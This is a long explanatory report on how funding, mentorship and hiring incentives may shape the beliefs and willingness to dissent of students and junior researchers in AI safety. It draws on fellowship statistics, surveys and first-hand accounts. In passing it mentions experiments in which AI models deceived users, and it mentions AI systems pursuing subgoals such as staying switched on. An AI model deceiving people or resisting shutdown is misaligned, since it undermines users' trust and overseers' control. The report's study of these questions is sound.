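# Social Rewards for Belief and the Safety of Dissent among Students and Junior Researchers in AI Safety

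## Which beliefs are rewarded in AI safety circles, and how agreement can arise

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Many people enter it young, through a student group, an online course or a short research fellowship, and then look for a first job at a non-profit or a company that builds advanced AI. The term "safety-adjacent communities" includes all of these places, the forums where their members argue, and the funders who pay for most of it. Senior people in these communities tend to hold strong views about how soon AI will overtake human workers and how badly that could go, and they also decide who gets mentored, funded and hired. The question is whether expecting reward or punishment for particular beliefs changes what newcomers say, what they come to believe and what they dare to question.

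### From student group to first job

Students often start in a university group that runs talks and reading circles. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, a project that helps students found such groups, counted them at 37 of the top 100 US universities in July 2026. It says that top recruits often go from vague interest to a full-time job in six to twelve months. At the University of Virginia, the group VAISI presents a position on AI's timing and danger before students sign up. On its home page, the group says that advanced AI could arrive sooner than expected and could bring existential risks as well as great benefits, and it invites visitors to a meeting with free dinner.

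Many people then take an introductory course. BlueDot Impact, which began as reading groups in Cambridge, taught 400 people in 2022 and reports having trained more than 10,000 by 2026. Fellowships pair a junior researcher with a senior one for a few months. MATS, which runs mainly in Berkeley and London, offers twelve weeks with a mentor from a company such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, or from a non-profit such as Redwood Research. It pays a stipend of $6,400 a month and covers housing, meals and travel. By its own count, 75% of the alumni who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security.

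Much of the field's argument happens outside journals, on the forum LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* points out that people can join the Alignment Forum only once existing members have come to trust their work, and that a job in AI alignment is not enough by itself. The article also describes a Bay Area scene in which researchers' close friends, partners and colleagues often work in the same office or at one of the big AI companies.

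### Why juniors depend on so few people

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly on the technical side of the field, about whom they hire and what stops them hiring more. They said senior people were in shortest supply. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before quality drops, so organisations look for recruits who need hardly any supervision, and they feel they can't risk a bad hire. Employers rely most on having worked with the candidate or, failing that, on a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague. They learn less from credentials, interviews and even publications. These are impressions from conversations rather than counts, and MATS has some interest in the finding because it provides references from mentors.

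For summer 2026, 2,203 people applied to MATS and 126 (5.7%) received offers, according to its *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, part of an unsigned working analysis. In summer 2022 the programme took a third of its applicants. Near the end of the process, mentors rank the people they want. MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation got onto a mentor's list 19.6% of the time, against 7.2% for everyone else. Part of that gap probably reflects preparation, because someone who already has a referee in the field has usually done some work in it.

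Applications to AI safety programmes have grown faster than jobs in the field. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports that completed applications to MATS rose from 1,184 to 2,210 over five cohorts, with two dips along the way. Kairos (2026), which supports university groups and runs the research programme SPAR, reported 6,000 applications to SPAR in one round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that applications to the fellowship were growing by 40% to 70% a year and the field itself by about 25%.

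Funding is also concentrated. Rough estimates in the *AI safety funder bulletin* put 2025 giving to AI safety at about $400 million from Coefficient Giving, a grant maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, and about $60 million from the next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy. The bulletin projects $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, $350 million from Longview and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation in 2026, which would narrow the gap in relative terms. A student can currently join a Kairos-supported group, take a BlueDot course and finish at MATS, and Coefficient Giving helps to fund all three organisations. In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026), Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, recalls strategy meetings at which people asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. His anecdote is about grantees in general rather than AI safety, and his advisory business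 and fund could gain if giving were less concentrated.

Kairos is piloting a shared database of programme participants and job applicants, which it hopes will become the standard place to look for recruits. Candidates can read their own entries and opt out. The database should help an unknown student get noticed, but it could also spread one programme's opinion of that student much more widely.

### Timelines and risk estimates

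People in these circles often discuss two estimates. A person's timelines are their estimate of when AI will match or exceed people at most work. Their risk estimate, often called p(doom), is the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or permanent loss of control.

In February 2026, 59 people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, answered a survey and agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. The question did not mention AI, so it was slightly broader than a question about AI risk. The survey also asked by what year the chance of artificial general intelligence would reach 50%, which the organisers defined as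 AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The median answer was 2033, the middle half fell between 2031 and 2036, and nobody named a year after 2045.

These leaders plainly have no shared position on risk, though their timelines are much closer together. But the sample includes only people whom the organisers invited, who accepted, and who were willing to have their answers made public. When a critic objected that the guest list leaned heavily towards one cluster of organisations and ideas, an organiser conceded that this was fair for an event about existential risk.

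Other samples give very different estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard had a median estimate in the 40–60% band before the event began. The question was slightly adapted from a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. People who attend an event on AI risk are self-selected, and more than two years of AI progress separate the two polls. Still, a student who says 10% would have seemed more worried than the typical researcher in the 2023 survey and less worried than the typical person at the Summit.

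### What makes a belief fashionable

A fashionable belief is one that brings approval, standing or opportunity in a given group, whether or not it is true. Belief in evolution is fashionable in biology departments, for example, and it is also correct. Showing that a view is rewarded in AI safety therefore doesn't show that it is mistaken. The useful test of whether a view is rewarded is to ask whether someone who argued the opposite equally well would have done equally well.

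Nobody has run that test on a fellowship, but MATS has figures that come near it. To find out whether people were applying for the right reasons, MATS had applicants for summer 2026 rank a set of AI risks, and scored each ranking from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ordering. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 15.1% of applicants in the highest-scoring fifth and 3.8% of those in the lowest. A randomly chosen applicant whom a mentor ranked has a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked applicant about 65% of the time, where chance would give 50%. MATS attributes most of this to screening before mentors see anyone. The evidence for that is thin, since the figure falls only to 61% among applicants for empirical research who reached the final stage.

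This association could have an innocent explanation. Strong researchers may know the field better and so know its standard ordering of risks. But the number of safety courses and programmes an applicant had been through barely predicted ranking (52.5% on the same measure), so familiarity may not fully explain the association, though a count of courses is a crude measure of familiarity. In its overall recommendations, MATS (2026) advises keeping the score as a low-effort screen without trusting it blindly.

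MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* explains that mentors also rate fellows after admission, on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and "mission alignment". The four ratings correlate so closely that MATS treats them as a single impression of overall quality, a halo effect. This makes it hard to separate a mentor's opinion of a fellow's work from the mentor's opinion of whether the fellow cares about the right things.

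Agreement can arise without anyone at the top enforcing a view, and Kidd tries not to enforce one. In The Cognitive Revolution interview, Kidd preferred not to hold loud opinions on timelines and likened MATS to an index fund that spreads its bets. The host asked whether someone who expected AGI in 2063 would be alone at MATS. Kidd said there was plenty of room, because AI systems might soon compress decades of research into a short period, which makes projects that are slow to produce results worth starting now. Someone who expected AGI in 2063 would reject that reason, even though it supports including their research.

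Some research methods also become fashionable. Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to reverse-engineer what happens inside a neural network) "misguided" and blames it on the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and of grant makers. Applicants study such preferences closely. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg describes reading mentor pages project by project to make an educated guess at what senior people think will reduce the risk.

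Other institutions reward different beliefs. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the bar there for claims about how good AI will be is "much, much lower" than the bar for talking about its downsides. Attitudes in university departments have changed. Until quite recently, most academics dismissed work on AI alignment as "very fringe", according to David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their attitude to the suspicion people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion, and now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among students. A doctoral student who kept the same high estimate of AI risk throughout this period could have seen it go from an embarrassment to a help in finding work.

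### One sentence, five histories

Hanna, an invented student, joins her university's AI safety group in September and estimates the risk at 10%. The next summer, over lunch at a fellowship, someone asks her again and she says "about 30%".

She may have changed her mind because of what she learned. Over the year she read experiments in which AI models deceived their users, and she watched the models improve faster than she had expected. Other people saw the same things and changed their views in the same direction. Public events can also shift many people at once. Kairos says many recent applicants trace their interest in AI safety to particular events, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. If shared evidence is the cause, the agreement at the table isn't suspicious.

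The agreement at the lunch could also come from selection, where people agree because those who already hold a view join, gain admission or stay. Suppose twenty students started at 10%, and over the year each drifted a little up or down for private reasons. Those who drifted to 3% lost interest and went into other work, so they are missing from the lunch. Nobody pressured Hanna at any point, but she happened to drift up, so she applied, and a programme that liked her ranking of the risks let her in.

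Hanna's mentor has worked on the problem for ten years and says 30%. Hanna cannot check the whole argument, so she accepts the number, much as she would accept a doctor's. Deference, which means adopting a view because you think the person who holds it is better informed, is often sensible. But if five juniors defer to the same mentor, six people at the table say 30% and only one of them has worked it out.

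In another version of the example, Hanna still thinks 10%, but her mentor will write the reference on which her next job depends, and she fears that answering 10% will make her look as if she has not understood the problem. So she says 30%. Self-censorship means withholding or softening a view for fear of the consequences of stating it, and Hanna goes further by stating a view she does not hold. A chilling effect is a fall in questioning caused by expected punishment. It can occur even if the expectation is wrong, and perhaps no one has ever suffered for saying 10%. If others at the table are doing the same as Hanna, most of them now misjudge what most of them think, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Hanna may also have decided that being wrong alone would hurt her career more than being wrong with others, which is the motive behind what economists call reputational herding.

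Finally, the rewards may have changed what Hanna believes. Approval and prospects seem to go with the higher estimate, so without noticing, she starts to look for flaws in arguments for low risk and insights in arguments for high risk. This is motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one has reason to want. She sincerely believes her estimate and would write 30% even on an anonymous form. She would do the same if she had reached that figure by following the evidence, and she could not easily tell by introspection which had happened.

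Real cases will often have several causes. Hanna could go from 10% to 15% because of evidence, to 20% out of respect for her mentor, and then round up to 30% to fit in with the people around her.

Disagreements about the culture of AI safety are mostly about which of these histories is common, and evidence could in principle answer the main questions. Do juniors who argue well for an unwelcome estimate actually lose references, offers or grants? Do juniors adjust what they say, whether or not that danger is real? Do rewards change what they privately believe as well as what they say? Does the group make more mistakes as a result? The answers to the first three questions don't settle the last, because a group can reward a belief that happens to be correct, and people who speak freely can still all be wrong.

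## The case that rewards bend belief and silence doubt in safety circles

Critics who think rewards distort belief in AI safety mostly describe ordinary pressures that add up, and rarely accuse anyone of lying or deliberately punishing dissenters. They say that people with certain forecasts get funding more easily, newcomers learn which answers make them look serious, and employers prefer people who already agree. Most of these critics have worked inside the circles they criticise. Several were writing about effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. AI safety drew many of its early recruits and much of its funding from that movement, so their complaints largely apply to AI safety too, though less closely now that it has its own student groups and programmes.

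### Money and the treatment of critics

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that was among the first to warn about advanced AI, argued that discussion of when AGI would arrive leaned towards early dates for reasons unrelated to the evidence. She gave two reasons. The first was that people who need funding can make a stronger case for getting it now if AGI is close. The second was how the field treats its critics. Her example was the hostile replies AI researchers gave on Twitter to Gary Marcus, a psychologist who repeatedly said in public that deep learning needed to be extended before it could reason.

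Taylor did not argue that AGI must be far off because technology executives expected it soon, or claim that anyone was consciously lying. She compared the process to a pyramid scheme, which works the same way whether or not the person running it believes in it. She also accepted that there was some pressure towards mainstream estimates, which at the time put AGI further off.

The Marcus example was weak. One of the researchers Taylor quoted replied that she had taken the remark slightly out of context, and she added a note to that effect. Another reader thought the researchers were annoyed because Marcus seemed to be claiming credit for an idea, in which case their irritation is little evidence of how the field treats doubt. The blogger Scott Alexander objected that one could write an equally persuasive essay about bias towards long timelines.

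Taylor also thought the technical arguments for early AGI had little merit, and said she would otherwise have written a very different essay or none. AI progress since 2019 is strong evidence against that view, but her point about incentives doesn't depend on it, because a prediction of early AGI can be both profitable and correct.

### Questions that are really about membership

Anna Salamon, who taught at workshops on AI risk for computer scientists, described how social pressure can reach a student at a workshop in a single conversation. In *Narrative Syncing* (2022), she contrasts "It will probably rain tomorrow", which describes the world, with "We don't shout around here", which is an attempt to settle how a group behaves. She uses "narrative syncing" to mean speech whose main purpose is to agree on how "we" think or talk about something. It is often harmless. For example, someone has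 to announce that the colloquium is at three on Wednesdays, and the announcement makes it true.

Problems start when a statement that looks like a description of the world works as a rule for the group. Salamon gives the example of Alec, a composite of several workshop participants, who asks which careers he should go into if he wants to help with AI risk. In one version of the conversation, she tells him truthfully that she isn't sure, suggests that he work out his own view of how things could go well, and mentions a few organisations that are hiring. Alec is visibly frustrated and asks why he signed up for the programme. In another version, she tells him to study machine learning or computer engineering and then apply to AI safety organisations. Alec says "Okay", and Salamon comes away feeling vaguely dirty.

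Salamon thinks Alec wanted to know which careers would make the community treat him as a real member, someone it should include and support. He could learn that from the tidy answer, while the honest one sounded like a refusal to cooperate. It was also confusing, because the workshop staff did help decide who was inside the community and which ideas counted as legitimate. If she had the conversation again, Salamon would tell Alec outright that the group tries not to have an approved answer, then offer her own view with a warning that others disagree and that she might change her mind.

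Salamon thinks disguised narrative syncing does two kinds of harm. People mistake a social move for information, and change their beliefs in ways they wouldn't if they understood this. It also discourages inquiry, since anyone who questions the statement seems to be breaking a rule. Suppose a senior researcher at a fellowship lunch says "we have about five years". If that is a forecast, a junior who thinks it is fifteen can say so and perhaps learn something. If it is also how people there show that they take the problem seriously, the same reply sounds like a lack of commitment. Other juniors may treat the remark as expert evidence.

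Salamon says that few people have checked the idea and that most people who do this don't realise it could be harmful. She also infers Alec's motives from his expression. A student who must choose next term's courses could be just as annoyed to hear that he should develop his own model of the problem, without caring about membership. But Salamon's account explains why newcomers may ask for the approved opinion before anyone tries to impose one, which a simple story about fear does not.

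### Hiring people who already agree

Employers can also reward agreement by hiring for it. Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher who drew on her experience of effective altruism between 2015 and 2020, objected to its organisations' preference for "value-aligned" colleagues. She understood that people who share goals, assumptions and vocabulary spend less time arguing, which a movement that wants the most good per dollar will see as efficient. But she couldn't find a public definition of value alignment. Different writers seemed to mean support for the movement, a shared worldview, or agreement about which problems mattered most. When the standard is undefined, applicants can do little except resemble the people who already have jobs. Mentors at MATS still rate fellows on "mission alignment", though outsiders can't tell how each mentor interprets it.

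Cremer's main worry was that the movement would lose the ability to notice its own mistakes. In her view, it welcomed small disagreements, and this reassured everyone that criticism was working, but it took deeper disagreements as a sign that the critic did not belong. The movement's admiration for intelligence made this worse. A junior colleague who questions a leader's puzzling decision invites everyone to assume that the junior has missed something, not that the leader is wrong. Hanna feared the same reaction to saying 10%.

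Cremer compared surveys of moral philosophy as evidence of uniformity. In 2019, 81% of effective altruists leaned towards consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results, against 23% of professional philosophers in a separate survey. She allowed that consequentialism might simply be correct, and the gap would also be expected if a movement about producing good results attracts people who care about results. Her testimony about silence is more relevant. Other members told her that they shared her worries but kept quiet because they feared losing respect or funding, though she does not say how many members told her this.

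She later experienced some of this herself. In 2021 Cremer and Luke Kemp published *Democratising Risk*, a critique of how researchers study existential risk. In Cremer's account, people had discouraged them from publishing it, and they had worried about their funding. William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, replied publicly that it pained him to hear this and offered to fund other in-depth criticism of the movement's ideas. It is less clear whether this would reassure a junior researcher, since the warnings came while Cremer and Kemp were deciding whether to publish and the offer came afterwards.

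### What happens in student groups

Dave Banerjee joined Columbia University's effective altruism group in his first year and later became its president. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (Banerjee, 2023), he described how he came to hold a fashionable belief and then rewarded other students for holding it. Three months after getting involved, he flew to San Francisco for a conference and a retreat. At the retreat, almost everyone he met told him that AI safety was the most important problem to work on. He knew too little to argue, so he nodded. He went home calling himself a longtermist (someone who gives great moral weight to the far future) and putting AI safety first.

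At later events, people rewarded him socially for saying so. When he began to have doubts, he had to explain them, although nobody had asked him to explain the belief. Banerjee thinks retreats are especially bad for judgement. A student spends five days hearing confident claims about unfamiliar subjects, with no time to look up counterarguments, and anyone who disagrees with the organisers stands out among strangers.

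The most telling evidence in *University EA Groups Need Fixing* is Banerjee's account of his own conduct. In the last week of an introductory course he was leading, he asked the five participants which problem they thought most pressing. Two picked AI safety, although they had never studied or worked on AI, two picked global health, and one picked climate change. Banerjee urged the two who had picked AI safety to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced fellowships, and did not follow up with the other three. He rewarded a belief without showing any hostility to those who didn't share it, and the other three may never have known what they missed. The effect on who stays is the same even if the organiser sincerely thinks AI is the most urgent problem and could defend spending his limited time on students who want to work on it.

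Banerjee received what he calls an outrageous amount of money to run the group, but he doubts it made him take the role more seriously. He also suspects he overestimates how much course leaders influence anyone, because the students who become most involved usually arrive with a similar outlook. He knows other universities' groups mainly through conversations with their organisers.

In a comment on *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, MacAskill said that he too had felt what seemed like social pressure to hold particular beliefs, such as high estimates of existential risk from AI. His biggest worry about his own beliefs was that he might have had very different ones in another social environment. He also explained why well-meaning people would apply such pressure. To someone who thinks the world is about to end, a person who disagrees is "at best useless and at worst harmful", because they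 are spreading misinformation. Local groups add to the pressure because they want to succeed, and new AI safety researchers are much easier to count than people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions.

The admission carries some weight because MacAskill helped build the movement and had little to gain from making it. He added that core researchers are often more uncertain than the general mood suggests, and that most researchers at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute were sceptical about existential risk from AI. If he was right, some students were adapting to a consensus that many senior people did not share, which can easily lead to pluralistic ignorance.

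The discussion that followed raised another reason groups might recruit for one belief. A participant argued that recruiting is worth more for existential risk, which needs people who care enough to figure out for themselves what to do, than for bed nets, which money can buy through people outside the movement. Another answered that this could fill the movement with people worried about existential risk, whether or not it was the right priority, because organisers had gone looking for them. People who don't fit may never join. *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*, an earlier critique that influenced Banerjee, is by someone who stayed out along with several friends and who thinks this style of recruiting often drives away the people the movement needs most.

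Banerjee's retreat combined an intense atmosphere with a preferred answer, but intensive events need not push a conclusion. One commenter had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran reasoning workshops and deliberately used a similar atmosphere to make people more open to changing their minds. The commenter recalled that many of the staff were convinced that existential risks needed urgent work, but they taught methods of thinking and never discussed how to apply them to AI safety.

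*Are we cooked?* (2026) is a more recent account by a Carnegie Mellon University student who attended a weekend workshop run by the Harvard and MIT AI safety groups in March 2026. It is useful because the student wrote down some opinions on the flight there. The student thought that the world would not end in five years, so students should not drop out, and strongly distrusted AI companies. On the first day, an Anthropic employee asked the audience for their probabilities that AI would kill more than a billion people under various scenarios. By that night, the student was wondering whether working at OpenAI might be acceptable for someone with good intentions. Over the weekend there was much talk of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arriving in two to six years, and only one speaker came from academia.

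The student wanted an academic career and had never expected much pushback for it. At the workshop, people asked whether it would have enough impact given how little time was left, and the student came to think this was a fair criticism. Someone also remarked on the student's claim that AI could not replace "true knowledge", and on the way home the student wondered whether the claim had been a way of coping. By the end of the workshop, the student had clearly moved towards the view that AI might soon automate research, but still planned to go to graduate school, wanted much stronger regulation, and thought that people there paid too little attention to other dangers. The student had also expected researchers with short timelines to oppose regulation, but found that many supported it.

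This could have been social pressure or a good education. Two days of conversation with knowledgeable people ought to change some of a student's opinions, and this student argued back and then published the disagreements. But the workshop also closely fits Banerjee's description of retreats. The student spent nearly every minute from ten in the morning until five the next morning thinking or talking about AI safety, and described a lonely, reflective mood over the following days that others who had attended such workshops also recognised.

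Testimony like this is good evidence that some people feel pressure, but it can't show how common the pressure is. People who leave feeling betrayed, as Banerjee says he did, may write long public posts, while contented members have less reason to write and frightened ones have a reason not to. Witnesses also can't settle whether approval changed their minds. Banerjee is sure that it changed his, but he was also hearing many of the arguments for the first time. He decided that he had been duped after rereading the movement's critics, including the anonymous *Doing EA Better*, which complains that effective altruists work hard on individual bias and neglect how groups go wrong. That change of mind could have had social causes too.

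### When a funder favoured longer timelines

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, thinks the most powerful funder in AI safety spent years rewarding calm about AI rather than alarm. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) argued that before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) let badly mistaken views about AI control its grants. He pointed to two reports by its staff: Ajeya Cotra's, from 2020, put the median date for transformative AI about thirty years away, and Joe Carlsmith's put the risk from power-seeking AI at about 5%. Yudkowsky recalls staff telling him in person that views like these would determine MIRI's chances of funding, so MIRI should address them if it wanted money.

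He said in advance that inviting dissenters to give talks or come to parties would not impress him, because an organisation can tolerate disagreement and still ignore it when deciding what to fund. He wanted evidence that people with shorter timelines and higher risk estimates had directed substantial funding. This is a stricter test than whether juniors can disagree safely, but juniors also need work, and freedom to speak is worth less to them if only people who share one forecast get paid.

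Yudkowsky's charge had included effective altruists at Oxford, and Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, answered that part. In 2017 Ord had run an exercise in which staff at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, plotted their probabilities of when AGI would arrive without seeing one another's answers. The eight median dates he reported ranged from 2024 to 2079, and the middle of the group was 2034. If there was pressure in Oxford towards long timelines, it had not produced much agreement or optimism.

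The replies about Open Philanthropy were more mixed. In the LessWrong discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a researcher who had worked at a Berkeley centre that the funder supported agreed that thirty years and 10% were reasonable summaries of its views around 2020. But the researcher also remembered asking someone from Open Philanthropy for an opinion, and the person refused because the funder did not want grantees to fit their beliefs to its own. The researcher found this frustrating and conceded that grantees might have conformed anyway. In this account, people deferred to the funder a lot, but mostly because they thought its staff reasoned well, and the community around Yudkowsky deferred to him for much the same reason.

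Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, said he had never planned only for distant dates. In 2021 he gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance by 2036 and about 50% by 2060, but he had also spent a lot of time considering what the organisation should do if it had ten, five or three years. Another respondent said staff often aimed grants at short timelines and high risk because they thought they could make more difference in those cases. A researcher who disagreed with the median forecast could therefore still have got funding. Karnofsky now puts the chance above 50% by about 2031, and the leaders surveyed before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security had a median of 2033. A student who had copied the funder's view in 2020 would now look complacent.

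One participant recalled a private talk in 2018 at which two people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality. They feared that speaking openly would draw others into AI without convincing them that it was dangerous. If the recollection is accurate, outsiders were misjudging what insiders thought, and this didn't require anyone to fear for their career.

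The dispute also produced a rough test of whether people were telling Open Philanthropy what it wanted to hear. Yudkowsky suggested that researchers know "implicitly where their bread is buttered", and that this, together with selection, could explain why a grant maker could hire superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) and get forecasts of AI progress that were far too low. A respondent compared those forecasts with the funder's own. In a 2020 report, Cotra had predicted training runs costing $1 billion by 2025, while in 2022 the superforecasters expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million. Forecasters who wanted to flatter Open Philanthropy should have predicted much faster progress.

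Yudkowsky replied that the funder might have been signalling that it wanted disagreement in only one direction, and noted that its essay contest had given its prizes to arguments for later dates and lower risk. The respondent thought one could just as easily argue that the funder would want forecasters more extreme than itself, to make its own views look moderate. An explanation that fits either result is hard to test, and Yudkowsky conceded that the superforecasters might have written an honest report and been worse at predicting AI than he had assumed.

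## The case that agreement comes from evidence, selection and reasonable deference

Most people at Hanna's lunch would still say about 30% if they felt no pressure and agreed only because of shared evidence, selection and trust in the mentor. People who defend the culture of AI safety think this is roughly what happens. No single author makes their whole case, but they argue that critics have listed pressures in one direction without showing that they outweigh the pressures in the other. They also argue that newcomers are right to lean on people who know more, and that many members agreed with each other before they met. Finally, they say that AI has progressed about as fast as the worried people predicted, so perhaps those people were following the evidence all along.

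### What a list of biases can prove

When Taylor argued that money and the treatment of critics favoured early dates for AGI, Scott Alexander asked her to imagine someone who called the Democratic Party a scam and pointed out that many Democrats support it because of their demographic group, their family or the party's advertisements. All of that could be true, but it doesn't show that Democrats are the ones who are wrong if the person never mentions that the same things influence Republicans or tries to estimate which influences are stronger.

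Alexander made the same point with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose a good essayist could find five striking examples of pressure towards early dates in 90% of the worlds where that pressure is stronger, and in 80% of the worlds where the pressure towards late dates is stronger. A reader who started out 50% confident that the pressure towards early dates is stronger should finish the essay 53% confident.

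Taylor answered that judges don't dismiss a case just because a lawyer could argue anything, since some cases are stronger than others. She doubted that she could have written an equally compelling essay about bias towards long timelines without lying. But six years later, Yudkowsky wrote something close to that essay when he accused Open Philanthropy of letting long timelines and low risk estimates control its grants. His essay is about as persuasive as hers, as Alexander would have predicted.

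So we can't tell from Taylor's examples which way the whole field leans. Alexander's suggestion, a survey asking AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying, would provide much better evidence. His objection matters less for an individual student, because opposite pressures cancel out only if they act on the same person. If Hanna's mentor expects AGI in five years, a professor at another university who finds the whole subject embarrassing doesn't offset the pressure on her to agree.

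### When a novice should defer

*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006) discusses when it is rational to adopt someone else's opinion. On its account, you treat a weather forecaster as an expert if your probability of rain, given that hers is 60%, is also 60%, and likewise for any other number she might give. If you know something she doesn't, such as that you have been secretly seeding the clouds, you should adopt the probability she would have if you told her. A junior researcher with a new experimental result is in a similar position. The mentor's opinion predates the result, so the junior should ask what the mentor would think after seeing it.

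Elga thinks complete deference is rarely right, because nobody deserves to be believed whatever they say. If the weather forecaster were confident that it would rain eggplants, you would conclude that she was crazy. Elga focuses on disagreements with an "epistemic peer", someone you consider as good as you are at judging the question. When you and a peer study the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions, he says you should give the two conclusions equal weight. Otherwise you could compare answers with a friend on many questions, assume she made most of the mistakes, and decide that you were the better judge when you had learned only that you disagreed.

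A newcomer usually isn't the peer of someone who has worked on AI risk for ten years, so the same reasoning favours giving the senior person's view more weight than one's own. *In defence of epistemic modesty*, by Gregory Lewis, argues for a strong form of this idea, in which how a question looks to you should count for no more than how it looks to anyone else equally competent. In his view, to reject the experts' view you need there to be a good number of fields in which experts do badly, and you need to be able to tell reliably which fields those are.

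This supports a student who defers, but doesn't determine whom she should defer to. Hanna could defer to her mentor, who says 30%, or to the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, whose median was 5%. By choosing the mentor, she has already decided that the relevant experts are the people who study AI risk and not the people who build AI. Elga offers no general method for judging how good an adviser is, which he calls a huge question that depends on the subject. Lewis himself thought the community around LessWrong had one big success, on AI, and little else. A modest newcomer in 2017 might well have deferred to mainstream AI researchers and ignored AI safety altogether.

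Agreement is also stronger evidence when people reached it separately. Suppose you and a colleague both start at 10%. Your evidence takes you to 30%, and different evidence takes her to 20%. The average is 25%, but if the two sets of evidence are independent, Bayes' theorem puts the combined probability at 49%. A commenter on Joey Savoie's *Deference Culture in EA* (2022) made this objection to giving everyone equal weight. It doesn't refute Elga, because his peers share their evidence. He also notes in passing that a fuller rule for many peers would have to consider how independently they reached their views. If six people at lunch had each reached 30% from separate evidence, instead of copying a mentor, Hanna should be far more worried than any of them.

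### Whether AI safety defers more than other fields

Savoie, who runs a programme that helps people start charities, thought that effective altruists deferred too much, but that the right amount depended on experience. He compares two invented donors. John has read one book about effective altruism and gives a tenth of his income to charities that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, recommends. Savoie thinks John is right to defer, given how little time he wants to spend. Sally has led a university group, works at an effective altruist organisation and knows of unusual opportunities that most people in the movement have missed. She spends several dozen hours looking into a couple of them, but then splits her donation between the movement's main funds because she thinks the grant makers know more. Savoie considers this a loss, because Sally could have found something the grant makers had missed,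 and their choices also depend on values she may not share.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, replied that effective altruists might not defer any more than the graduate students and law students he had known. In his account, effective altruists expect each other to give reasons, so they say when they are relying on someone else. People elsewhere say "I think X" and may not know why they think it. If he is right, some of the apparent evidence that people in AI safety are unusually deferential shows instead that they are unusually open about deferring.

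A respondent accepted the comparison but pointed out that effective altruism claims to have higher standards than other groups and should be judged by them. Kokotajlo agreed. He thought more people should defer less, and had been particularly frustrated by deference on AI timelines, a subject he knew well. Another commenter argued that experts have less of an advantage on moral philosophy and the distant future than in an established science, so a bright student has less reason to defer on those questions. An effective altruist who had spent nine years in physics and materials science disputed the comparison with academia, recalling that papers there had to cite actual evidence. The same person had seen people in the movement defer to bloggers with no expertise.

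Stefan Schubert, another participant, thought many effective altruists defer too little. He argued that people naturally give too much weight to their own beliefs and that the movement's consensus views are unusually well grounded. When someone asked for examples, he said they would depend on which projects you thought were mistakes. Savoie replied that many of the movement's most valuable projects had gone ahead against the advice of more experienced people. He also warned against treating time spent thinking about a question as a measure of reliability. An institute may hire people who already hold certain views, and outsiders often assume that someone has examined a question more carefully than anyone has. Nobody in the exchange had measured how much any group defers, so the claim about academia remains a reasonable guess.

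### People who already agreed

If people in AI safety agree because they have studied arguments that others haven't, people who know those arguments should tend to be more worried. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with experience in machine learning, of whom two thirds were academics and ten were safety researchers. Participants rated how well they knew several terms from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. 63% of participants had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it.

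People who knew the term better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks were overstated (a correlation of −0.23) or that we could always turn off a badly behaved AI (−0.30). Field found a similar pattern for scalable oversight, meaning methods of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the participants who knew that term well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we could always turn the AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it.

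That may be true of some sceptics, but the correlations are weak. The strongest, −0.30, accounts for only about 9% of the variation in answers. Familiarity with the terms had almost no relation to whether people thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 77% thought so. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship that funded the study.

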